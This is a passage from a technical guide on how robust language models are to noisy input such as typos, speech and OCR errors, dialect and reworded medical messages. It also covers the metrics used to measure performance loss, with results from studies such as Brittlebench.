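At least fifteen people per language judged whether sentences with typos looked natural. In English, they judged an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences natural when the typos came from MulTypo, and 4.8 of 15 when the typos ignored the keyboard layout. MulTypo scored significantly higher in all twelve languages except Arabic, where it scored 6.0 and the other typos scored 6.6.

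The study then put typos in 10 percent of words and averaged the results over several tasks. The table gives the relative percent drop in score for each of three model families. A negative number is a gain.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
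| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

Losses in Hindi were large for all three families. The study concludes that models are consistently most robust in English, but Qwen lost a larger share of its score in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic. A result for one language and model family therefore does not reliably predict the result for another.

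### Speech recognition

Many voice interfaces use a speech recogniser to transcribe a spoken question for the language model. Some dictation tools then use another language model to tidy the transcript. Hu and colleagues compared how five open models, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, handled simulated speech and simulated typing on six benchmarks. They used a small language model to rewrite the questions to resemble casual speech, a prepared talk, and speech tidied by dictation software.

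The relative drop averaged 9.7 percent for the spoken versions and 3.0 percent for typing errors. Much of the difference came from compressing the question into concise textbook language, which caused a drop of 24.1 percent. Without that edit, the average for speech would be 6.8 percent. Some of the compressed questions had changed meaning, and when the analysis included only those that a judge model accepted, the drop from compression was 14.9 percent.

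Spoken versions of the prompts lowered accuracy 6 to 7 points more than typing errors did on arithmetic and coding, where the model had to work out its own answer, but there was no difference on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Extended reasoning also reduced the loss from typing errors more than the loss from speech. For Qwen3-8B on 164 arithmetic problems, it removed the 7.3-point loss from random wrong letters but only reduced the loss from casual speech from 6.4 to 5.5 points.

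Nobody spoke in this study, so the transcripts contain no errors from misheard speech. Hu and colleagues had software that could read questions aloud in a synthetic voice and transcribe the recording. They didn't use it, partly because a synthetic voice is so clear that the transcripts would hardly differ from the original questions.

*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) tested transcripts of synthetic speech with added noise and found that one wrongly transcribed character could turn a question into a different one. The losses in accuracy were similar across language models, even though some models answered the questions much better than others. Warning the models that the transcript might contain errors changed the share of exactly correct answers by between −3.5 and +0.6 percentage points. Both results suggest that the information was already missing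 from the transcripts the models received.

Some speech recognition errors change the meaning of what the user said. The language model can be expected to handle "whether" for "weather", but not a transcript that names the wrong city, which is the recogniser's fault. A tester who wants to know what users will experience should still keep cases that change the meaning, but report them separately.

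In *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, speech recognisers with a lower word error rate, the usual measure of their quality, did not always lead to fewer wrong answers. The word error rate counts a mistake in "the" as heavily as one in the name of a medicine.

Models that take in audio directly avoid some of these errors. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compared such a model with a recogniser followed by a text model on noisy recordings. The audio model often identified the speaker's intent even when the transcript was badly garbled. But in one example, it misidentified a request for rap music as one for rock, while the transcript was correct.

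### Scanned text

Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of a page into text, makes different mistakes from those of a typist. In old books, for example, the letter s often has a long form that resembles an f, so a program may read "sail" as "fail".

*MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) used real OCR output from old newspapers, books and manuscripts, and corrected versions of the same passages. Language models wrote about 60,000 questions from the corrected text. Six models then answered each question twice, once from the corrected passage and once from the raw one. The table shows how often their replies contained the exact correct answer.

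| Language | Words with an error in the raw text | Score with corrected text | Loss with raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 percent | 53 to 60 percent | 4.0 to 8.7 points |
| French | 19 percent | 48 to 58 percent | 9.4 to 11.8 points |
| German | 87 percent | 11 to 18 percent | 6.7 to 11.4 points |

French had the fewest errors, but the models lost more accuracy in French than in English. The German results are hard to use because native speakers gave a sample of the questions an average of 1.6 out of 5 for both relevance and correctness.

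The English loss may be an underestimate. About 10,000 of the 10,875 English questions come from a collection whose text GPT-3.5 had corrected, and it may have left mistakes in the "clean" text, which would lower the clean score. On the 513 questions whose passages people had corrected by hand, Gemma-2-27B lost 11.9 points, compared with 4.0 on the whole English set, but those passages may also have come from worse scans.

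The scoring method also explains part of the loss. In one of the paper's examples, the German word "Bürgermeister" (mayor) had become "Bürgermeistet", and a model that named the right person copied the misprint into its answer. An exact comparison with the answer key marks that answer as wrong. Testers working with scanned text should therefore accept small spelling differences, or report scores both with and without this allowance.

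All these tests gave the model the right passage, but many real systems have to find it first. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) describes earlier studies in which OCR errors made that search less accurate, so a complete test would include the search.

### Second-language writing and dialect

People who write in a second language make mistakes in grammar and word choice as well as spelling. Collections of learners' essays with corrections are a source of such errors, and Belinkov and Bisk took some of their German and Czech misspellings from them. A tester can count how often learners with a given first language omit an article or choose the wrong preposition, then add those mistakes to a benchmark at the same rate.

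Random typos are a poor substitute for the errors that real users make. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English, among other groups. Models may respond differently to a patient who writes "I have pain since two days".

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that two models transcribed English speech about equally well in all the accents tested, with 5.8 to 9.1 percent of words wrong. The voices were synthetic, so this may not hold for real speakers with the same accents.

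Unlike the other sources, dialect is not a mistake. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly. An editor who "corrects" it to "he is working" changes the meaning. Speakers of the dialect should check any version of a test input that a tester or a language model writes.

The way someone writes also gives a model clues about who they are. Gourabathina and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that language models associate African American English with racial stereotypes. If a model answers the same question differently in two dialects, it may be treating their speakers differently, which is a problem of fairness as well as accuracy. Average accuracy can hide this, because a model may do better for one group and worse for another. Testers need to report results for each group and look at which way the answers changed.

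### Medicine as a worked case

Patients may write when they are ill, frightened or in a hurry, and a wrong answer can do serious harm. Two studies of medical text show that testing on imperfect input is useful but that the results can be hard to interpret.

Joshi and colleagues tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older model for medical text. All three classified the sentiment of tweets and the type of disease in medical abstracts, and the first two also answered questions about medical notes. The researchers altered the inputs with typos, homophones (words that sound alike, such as "heel" for "heal") and word deletions, each at three levels of severity.

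In 151 of 270 cases (56 percent), performance improved or fell by less than 5 percent of its original value. It fell by more than half in 15 cases, 12 of them with the GPT model. But the 270 cases are not independent, because the study counted three or four measures of the same run separately. Counting one measure per run leaves 72 cases.

| Change to the text | Improved or stable | Moderate loss | Loss of more than half |
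|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 15 of 24 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 17 of 24 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 8 of 24 | 12 | 4 |

The four worst results all came from deleting words, which often changes the meaning. The typos were severe, with 20 to 50 percent of the letters changed in each selected word. Results described as "stable" can still include a loss that could matter in medicine.

Some of the improvements are misleading too. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a neoplasm (a tumour), which is also a reasonable description. Altering key terms such as "carcinoma" or "cancer" made the model choose the expected label, which raised its score even though the abstract had lost important information.

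Gourabathina and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the treatment advice of four models, including GPT-4 and one specialised for medicine. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing conditions that affect only one sex. Llama-3-8B, one of the four models, then recorded whether each reply recommended managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or other resource.

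The study made nine kinds of changes to the patients' messages. A program inserted or replaced letters at 3 percent of character positions, which is about one typo for every five or six words. It also added spaces or line breaks and changed capitals and punctuation. A language model added dramatic phrases ("good heavens", "wow") or hedges ("kind of", "maybe") and changed or removed references to gender.

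The table shows the changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points, after the study subtracted the noise floor. The last column covers cases in which the model wrongly began to recommend managing at home, judged against clinicians' answers.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
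| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift towards recommending less medical care. That shift matters because a patient who wrongly stays at home may come to more harm than one who sees a doctor unnecessarily.

Female patients were affected most. When their messages were changed, models were more likely to advise them against seeing a clinician, even when they needed to see one. With extra spaces, models made about 7 percent more errors for female patients than for male patients. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men in several conditions, but models more often wrongly told women to manage at home. Similar gaps appeared when the study removed all references to gender and grouped patients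 by the gender that the model guessed, so removing those references is not enough to prevent unequal treatment.

The uncertain messages are harder to interpret, because "I think I might have chest pain" is weaker evidence of a problem than "I have chest pain", and a doctor could reasonably respond differently. Extra spaces and capitals don't raise this problem, since they give no information about the symptoms. Dramatic language falls in between. A model may sensibly reply to a frightened patient in a gentler tone, but a patient who calls a symptom "really" bad may also be reporting its severity. Clinicians could settle this by reading both versions without knowing which was the original.

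In a separate test on 1,333 diagnostic cases, seven kinds of edit lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, whether the model read a written case or a simulated conversation. Replacing full stops with exclamation marks lowered accuracy almost as much as adding typos. Because such different edits led to similar losses, part of the drop could come from some other difference between the clean and edited runs.

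### Do losses on generated noise predict losses on real noise?

The most direct comparison is in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, which tested Gemma-3-4B in English, German, French and Hindi with random typos, keyboard-based typos from MulTypo and misspellings from the Wikipedia collection. These are the scores with errors in 10 percent of words.

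| Task | Random typos | Keyboard-based typos | Wikipedia errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 56.25 | 55.83 | 57.65 |
| Reading comprehension | 74.83 | 76.58 | 73.07 |
| General knowledge | 35.73 | 43.43 | 37.80 |
| Mathematics | 46.90 | 53.80 | 53.30 |
| Translation | 35.47 | 35.35 | 35.20 |

On mathematics, the score with keyboard-based typos was within half a point of the score with Wikipedia errors, while random typos lowered the score far more. On general knowledge, random typos gave the closer match. Averaged over the five tasks, the difference from the score with Wikipedia errors was 2.4 points for random typos and 2.3 for keyboard-based ones.

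At higher severities, the keyboard-based typos hurt the model's performance less than real errors from Wikipedia did. With errors in 70 percent of words, the model scored 38.8 on mathematics with keyboard-based typos, 16.4 with Wikipedia errors and 12.0 with random typos. Human judges had found the keyboard-based typos more natural, so a typo that looks natural does not necessarily do the same harm as a real one.

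The Wikipedia errors are an imperfect standard because the collection includes some changes of meaning and the program inserted the errors in random places. The comparison also covers only one small model.

Generated noise may be better for ranking models than for predicting how much real noise will lower their scores. *SCENEBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audio, compared synthetic clips with human recordings. Scores differed and rankings on individual tasks changed, but models that did well on the synthetic clips generally did well on the recordings too. This may not hold for typed questions.

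These studies lack the other comparisons needed to answer the question. Hu and colleagues did not record human speakers, and Piryani and colleagues did not compare real OCR errors with artificial ones. Both medical studies used only generated perturbations, even though some of the Reddit messages already contained real typos. Joshi and colleagues and Gourabathina and colleagues both plan to use more natural data.

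A tester can compare real and generated errors for a particular system using a few hundred real messages and their corrected copies. The loss from real errors is the drop in the model's performance from the corrected copies to the originals. To measure the loss from generated errors on the same questions, the tester runs the generator on the corrected copies, using the error rates counted in the originals. If the two losses are similar, the generator is a reasonable stand-in for real noise in larger tests with the same models and users. If they differ, its results are still useful for comparing models but should not be used to estimate what users will experience.

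## Computing how much performance falls

After a model has answered the clean and altered questions, the tester has to summarise a grid of right and wrong answers. In the invented grid below, 1 is a right answer and 0 is a wrong one. The loss across these twenty answers is 19, 25 or 50 percentage points, depending on the calculation.

| Question | Clean | Typo | Spacing | Synonym | Paraphrase | Share right |
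|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 60% |

### Average loss

The two commonest measures are

accuracy drop = clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy

relative drop = accuracy drop ÷ clean accuracy.

Accuracy falls by 25 points on the typo version, a relative drop of 33 percent. Average accuracy over the four altered versions is 56.25 percent, a drop of 18.75 points, or a relative drop of 25 percent.

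The drop in percentage points is the number of additional wrong answers per hundred questions. The relative drop is fairer for comparing models that start from different accuracies, but it is misleading when accuracy is close to chance. A model that falls from 30 to 27 percent on four-option questions has a relative drop of only 10 percent, yet it has lost three of the five points that separated it from random guessing.

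To combine benchmarks of different difficulty, Hu and colleagues divide perturbed accuracy by clean accuracy on each benchmark and take the geometric mean of the ratios. Suppose a model falls from 90 to 81 percent on an easy benchmark and from 20 to 10 percent on a hard one. The drops are 9 and 10 points, but the ratios are 0.9 and 0.5. Their geometric mean is 0.67, a relative drop of 33 percent.

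Amazon's open-source testing library, which Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval*, describe, ignores the direction of each change. If *s* is the model's score on a clean question and *s*₁ to *s*ₚ are its scores on P altered versions, the library calculates

performance change = (|*s* − *s*₁| + … + |*s* − *s*ₚ|) ÷ P

and averages the result over all questions. In the grid this equals the ordinary drop, 18.75 points, because no question went from wrong to right. If the model had answered question C correctly in one altered version, the ordinary drop would shrink to 12.5 points and the performance change would grow to 25.

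The library's figure therefore measures how much scores change in either direction, not just how much they fall. A sample report in the paper gives a model a score of 0.075 out of 1 on a set of yes-or-no questions and a performance change of 0.096. A score of 0.075 cannot fall by 0.096, so some altered questions must have scored higher than their originals.

None of these measures detects when a model becomes less sure of its answer without changing it. The Brier score does, by adding up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and 1 for the correct option or 0 for the others. If a model's probability for the correct one of two options falls from 0.90 to 0.55, its accuracy stays the same but its Brier score worsens from 0.02 to 0.41. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.68 points at the higher severity, which was not statistically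 significant, but its Brier score worsened significantly. The larger models lost less accuracy, but their probabilities were not consistently more stable. Testers cannot always use the Brier score because some commercial models do not provide probabilities.

### Spread and the worst version

The range is the accuracy of the best version minus that of the worst. In the grid it is 75 − 50 = 25 points. One odd version can determine the range. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) tried ten wordings of the instructions on several open models and found one that sharply lowered every model's score on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They left it out of their analysis to avoid exaggerating the variation. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro still varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model.

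Reporting a model's lowest score as well as its highest can reveal differences between models whose highest scores are similar. On AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams, Yi-1.5-34B reached 71.1 percent and Llama-3-70B reached 72.4 percent, but their lowest scores were 60.6 and 68.8 percent.

Testers can also score each question by the version on which the model does worst. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) did this with ten paraphrases of each user request. In the grid, the worst single column scores 50 percent, but only question A is right in its worst version, so this method gives a score of 25 percent. When answers are marked only right or wrong, this score equals the share of questions answered correctly in every version.

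The share of questions that a model answers correctly in every version falls as the tester adds versions. If a model has a 95 percent chance of answering each version correctly, and its errors are independent, it will get every version right for about 77 percent of questions when there are five versions and 46 percent when there are fifteen. The share is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the number of versions.

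Nalbandyan and colleagues also calculate a consistency rate, which is the share of all pairs of versions that receive the same answer. Question B has ten pairs. Three match because both answers are right, and a fourth matches if the two wrong answers are the same, so its rate is 40 percent. On the same assumption about wrong answers, question D's rate is 60 percent, A's is 100, C's is also 100 even though the model never gets it right, and the average is 75.

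Two models can therefore be equally consistent but differ in accuracy. When Nalbandyan and colleagues moved the correct answer to different positions on MMLU-Pro, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B both had a consistency rate of 76 percent, but Llama-3.1-70B was 9.6 points more accurate.

### Loss as severity rises

Each drop in accuracy applies to only one severity, so to draw a curve, the tester measures accuracy at several severities and subtracts each result from clean accuracy. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) does this at five severity levels, using the 100 original word problems behind GSM-Symbolic.

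The study places most questions on the ladder by measuring how much of the text changed:

severity = 1 − 2M ÷ T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Changing "cat" to "cart" leaves three matching characters out of seven in total, so the severity is 1 − 6/7, or 0.14. Each kind of edit has its own boundaries between levels, so a level 3 paraphrase and a level 3 typo do not have to change the text equally.

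Two measures then summarize the curve. Stability is average accuracy weighted by each question's severity. The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80 percent of the model's clean accuracy.

Suppose the four altered columns of the grid were all typos, with severities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Stability would be 57.5 percent, slightly above the plain average of 56.25, because the model happened to do best at one of the higher severities. The collapse threshold would be 60 percent (0.8 × 75), and the model would already fall below it at severity 0.1, although it recovered fully at 0.3. One bad level can determine the collapse point, so it helps to look at the whole curve too.

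The table shows clean accuracy and stability, in percent, for the five kinds of edit that add nothing contradictory to the question.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
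| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |

o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash never collapsed on any of these edits. Phi-4-mini collapsed at level 2 for noise, and GPT-4o-mini at level 1 for irrelevant sentences and level 3 for extra background. An average over all five kinds would have concealed that the two weaker models fail on different things. Phi-4-mini also received a different instruction about how to format its answer, which may account for some of the contrast.

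The study's overall curve is less useful because most of its steep fall at level 5 comes from edits that don't preserve meaning. These edits give the question an impossible premise, so the right response is to refuse. For o4-mini, the curve falls from 98 percent on clean questions to 65 percent at level 5.

The 80 percent threshold is also a choice. A model with 98 percent clean accuracy can lose 19 points without counting as collapsed, though many users would notice a loss half that size.

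### How much of the variation comes from phrasing

A model's answers vary for two reasons: some questions are harder than others, and the same question may succeed in one version and fail in another. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses a standard rule of statistics, the law of total variance, to separate differences between questions from randomness in the model's answers to the same question. Researchers can apply the same rule to altered versions:

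total variance = variance of the questions' averages + average variance within each question.

For answers scored 1 or 0, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that are right. The grid has 12 right answers out of 20, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The average scores on the four questions are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0.8. Their squared distances from 0.6 are 0.16, 0, 0.36 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.14. The variances within the questions are 0, 0.24, 0 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.10. Phrasing therefore accounts for 0.10 ÷ 0.24, or 42 percent of the variation.

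This percentage is easy to misread. A model that always gets 95 of 100 questions right and gets the other five right in half of their versions scores 97.5 percent overall. Few users would call it fragile, but phrasing accounts for 51 percent of its variation because the total variation is so small. For a model that picks options at random, phrasing would account for close to 100 percent. Reports of this percentage should include the total variance and the clean accuracy.

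The share also doesn't show how far a benchmark score will move. The average accuracies of the five columns have a variance of only 0.015, which is 6 percent of the total variance. The remaining 0.085 of the variance within questions comes from different questions failing in different versions, and these changes partly cancel out when accuracy is averaged over questions.

This helps to reconcile two results. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of a model's variance to phrasing, but Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that four wordings of the prompt accounted for 2.7 percent on MMLU, with accuracy ranging only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent. Messing measured the uncertainty of the average score, where flips cancel, while Romanou and colleagues measured variation in individual answers. Messing's wordings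 also left the text of each question unchanged, so they were milder than typos. About 80 percent of the uncertainty in Messing's estimate came from which questions were in the sample, so a tester who wants a more precise average should add questions before adding wordings.

### Brittlebench: design and losses

Romanou and colleagues apply most of these measures together in *Brittlebench*, whose current version dates from October 2026. They ran two commercial and six open models on eight benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The other two are HumanEval, in which the model writes short programs, and GSM8K.

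The fifteen perturbations fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, deleted function words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
- Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- Added framing gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement of the question.
- Paraphrases by GPT-4o change the vocabulary, the syntax or both.

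The table gives the results on the six multiple-choice benchmarks when the prompt contains no solved examples. Clean accuracy is in percent and the losses are in percentage points. The "worst" columns give the loss from the most damaging edit in each group, which is the paper's headline figure. The "mean" columns give the average loss over all the edits in the group, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

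| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level, worst | Word-level, mean | Padding, worst | Padding, mean | Framing, worst | Paraphrase, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 3.22 | 1.87 | −0.20 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 5.53 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 2.48 | 5.41 | 4.01 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 2.73 | 16.47 | 6.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
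| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 3.48 | 7.17 | 3.54 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 3.81 | 6.65 | 3.16 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 3.74 | 10.51 | 8.31 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 5.79 | 21.61 | 9.49 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's performance. Typos caused the largest drop for six of the eight models, and runs of extra spaces caused the largest drop for Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. The average word-level change reduced performance by between a third and three-fifths as much as the worst one. Even that average is a larger drop than most users would see, because the default typo rate is so high.

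The paper's headline loss of about 21 percent comes from Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell by 21.61 percentage points, or half, when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt did not always help. With them, Qwen3-8B lost 27.34 points when quotation marks surrounded the prompt, and Qwen3-32B lost 18.26 points when the prompt contained typos. Tran gives a maximum loss of 12 percent, citing an earlier version of the paper.

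Tests that add padding may partly measure whether a model follows the answer format. A program read each answer from a tag that the model had to write, and marked the reply wrong if the answer was not there. With solved examples and quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.67 percent, far below what a model would earn by guessing an option for every question.

Unreadable replies may also inflate Claude's losses. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues left out questions whose answer the program could not read. Claude's clean accuracy was then 92.0 percent, compared with 78.64 percent in the main results, and its average loss from typos, deleted function words and extra spaces was 2.79 points, compared with 5.11. The separate analysis also gives more weight to the larger benchmarks, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from unreadable replies.

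GPT-5's results also need caution because it ran with minimal reasoning, and its clean accuracy was lower than that of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model. Romanou and colleagues say that its results are therefore a lower bound on its performance under perturbation, but more reasoning does not always reduce the loss. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the later GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard typos in thinking mode and 9.3 in standard mode. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both commercial models in Brittlebench, so its figures do not describe the companies' current models.

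Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. The values for the two Llama-3.1 models are near zero, but all three kinds of paraphrase raised their scores, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Three other models, which Romanou and colleagues tested on fewer benchmarks, followed the same broad pattern. Padding lowered Mistral-8B's score by 17.7 points and Gemma-3-4B's by 16.6.

The paper computes its confidence intervals by resampling the six benchmarks. The intervals for the loss from word-level changes are wide, at 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the table does not establish that Claude is more robust to these changes than GPT-5.

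### Brittlebench: combined edits and written answers

Romanou and colleagues also tested pairs of perturbations, but only with Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Reversing the order of the two edits could change the result considerably, and the second edit rarely offset the damage from the first. The worst of the many pairs lowered accuracy by about 45 percent. This shows that losses can compound, but the model was already unusually sensitive to quotation marks, and a typical message with two kinds of error would lower accuracy much less.

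On HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.56% to 1.83%. The models had copied the altered words into their programs. For example, when the prompt split the word "number" in two, the model split a variable name the same way, and the program failed to run although its logic was right. This is a failure for someone who needs working code, but it doesn't show whether the model understood the task.

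On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.05 to 20.47 percent, while added framing raised Llama-3.3-70B's from 53.75 to 65.58 percent. Llama-3.3-70B's clean score is suspiciously low, since the older and much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 74 percent on 100 questions from the same benchmark in *GSM-Symbolic*, where the prompt included solved examples. The 11.83-point gain from framing may mean that the clean prompt was poor.

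### Changes in model ranking

If every model loses the same amount, the ranking stays the same and a buyer who only wants the best model loses nothing by testing on clean input. Rank correlations measure how far this holds. Kostić and colleagues use Kendall's tau. Romanou and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which for *n* models without ties is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*).

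If two neighbouring models swap places in a ranking of six, each moves by one place. The squared differences in rank sum to 2, so Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings is 1 − 12 ÷ 210, or about 0.94.

On individual benchmarks, a single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. That figure includes any change in the order, even a swap between two models that were almost tied, so it is not the rate at which two models trade places, as Tran describes it. Without solved examples, the average correlation was 0.82 for typos and 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, but only 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks around the prompt. With solved examples, most correlations rose above 0.9.

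The models' ranking changes much less when scores are averaged over all six multiple-choice benchmarks than when they come from only one. In the paper's detailed results for prompts without solved examples, nine of the fifteen perturbations left the ranking of the six models unchanged. Each of the other six swapped two adjacent models. The quotation-mark perturbation, for example, put Qwen3-4B ahead of Qwen3-8B.

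Rankings also don't show how much performance falls. The synonyms that Kostić and colleagues tested lowered nearly every model's MMLU score but barely changed the models' ranking.

### What Brittlebench attributes to phrasing

Romanou and colleagues calculated the share of variance due to phrasing for each model and each benchmark. This share was roughly half for most of the open models, large and small, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Phrasing accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in difficulty were the main source on the other four benchmarks.

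They suggest that many models are already similarly competent on MMLU and GPQA, so only sensitivity to phrasing still distinguishes them. For GPQA, guessing is at least as plausible an explanation, because the questions are at graduate level and a model that does not know an answer may choose a different option each time the wording changes.

The shares are upper bounds. Each model answered each version only once, so any answer that would have changed on an identical second run counts as an effect of phrasing. The share also depends on which edits the tester includes, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, because harsher edits raise it. Testers can use the scores to compare models tested with the same fifteen perturbations, but a model's score could change with a different set. The scores can also miss instability, because the variance doesn't change when a model switches from one wrong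 answer to another.

### Open-ended answers

A summary or a letter has no single right answer, so there may be no accuracy to subtract. For open-ended text, Schwöbel and colleagues compare the model's reply to the clean input with its reply to the altered one, using the word error rate:

word error rate = (words inserted + deleted + substituted) ÷ words in the first text.

Turning "this is a cat" into "this is a dog" takes one substitution in four words, so the word error rate is 0.25. AWS's *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock* describes the same measure for general text generation on Bedrock. Bedrock changes prompts by lowercasing, adding keyboard typos, writing numbers as words, capitalising letters at random, and adding or deleting spaces.

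The word error rate measures differences in wording, not in quality or meaning. If the first reply is "The capital is Paris", the reply "Paris is the capital" has a rate of 1.0, because the first reply has four words and turning it into the second takes at least four edits. The reply "The capital is Lyon" has a rate of only 0.25, so a tester who relied on this measure would treat the harmless rewording as a bigger problem than the factual error.

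The rate also rises when a model varies its wording from one run to the next, as many do by design. Testers can use the rate to find replies worth reading if they also measure it between two replies to the same clean input.

For summaries, the library instead scores each summary against a reference text and reports the change in that score. If there is no reference, a judge model can grade both replies against written criteria without knowing which prompt produced each reply. The tester can then calculate the drop in the average grade as usual.

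### Which measure suits which decision

| Decision | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model to deploy | Accuracy on perturbed input, at a severity users would produce | Clean accuracy |
| Whether a new version of a model is sturdier | Accuracy drop on the same questions | Flips in each direction |
| Where a model is most fragile, across easy and hard benchmarks | Relative drop | Clean accuracy and the score from guessing |
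| Whether users can rely on an answer however they phrase the question | Share right in every version | Number of versions |
| How much noise a service can tolerate | Accuracy at each severity | How often users produce each severity |
| Whether to trust the order of a leaderboard | Rank correlation | Gaps between neighbouring models |
| Whether a benchmark separates easy questions from hard ones reliably | Share of variance due to phrasing | Total variance and the list of edits |
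| Which open-ended replies to read first | Word error rate | The rate between two replies to the same input |

Accuracy on the perturbed inputs is a better basis for choosing a model than the drop in accuracy, because a model with a smaller drop can still give more wrong answers. With quotation marks around the prompt, GPT-5 lost 0.77 percentage points and Qwen3-32B lost 4.64, yet Qwen3-32B still scored higher (76.89 percent against 73.20).

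The score on the worst version is a reasonable basis for decisions only when a single failure would be very harmful or when users are likely to produce that version. A hospital that receives messages in capital letters from an old pager system should test the model on capital letters and give that result full weight, regardless of the average over other edits. Otherwise, the mean over plausible edits is a better estimate of what users will experience.

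A short report can give clean accuracy, mean perturbed accuracy and the share of questions the model answers correctly in every version. For the grid, these are 75, 56 and 25 percent. Readers can calculate the absolute and relative drops from the first two, and can compare the third with the first to see how many of the model's correct answers depend on how the question is asked.

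## Telling a real effect from chance

Every comparison of clean and perturbed accuracy includes some variation unrelated to the edit, because models can give different answers to the same input.

### Why identical input gives different answers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one. When a setting called the temperature is above zero, the software makes a weighted random draw, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025). A model that gives the correct option a probability of 80 percent can therefore answer correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

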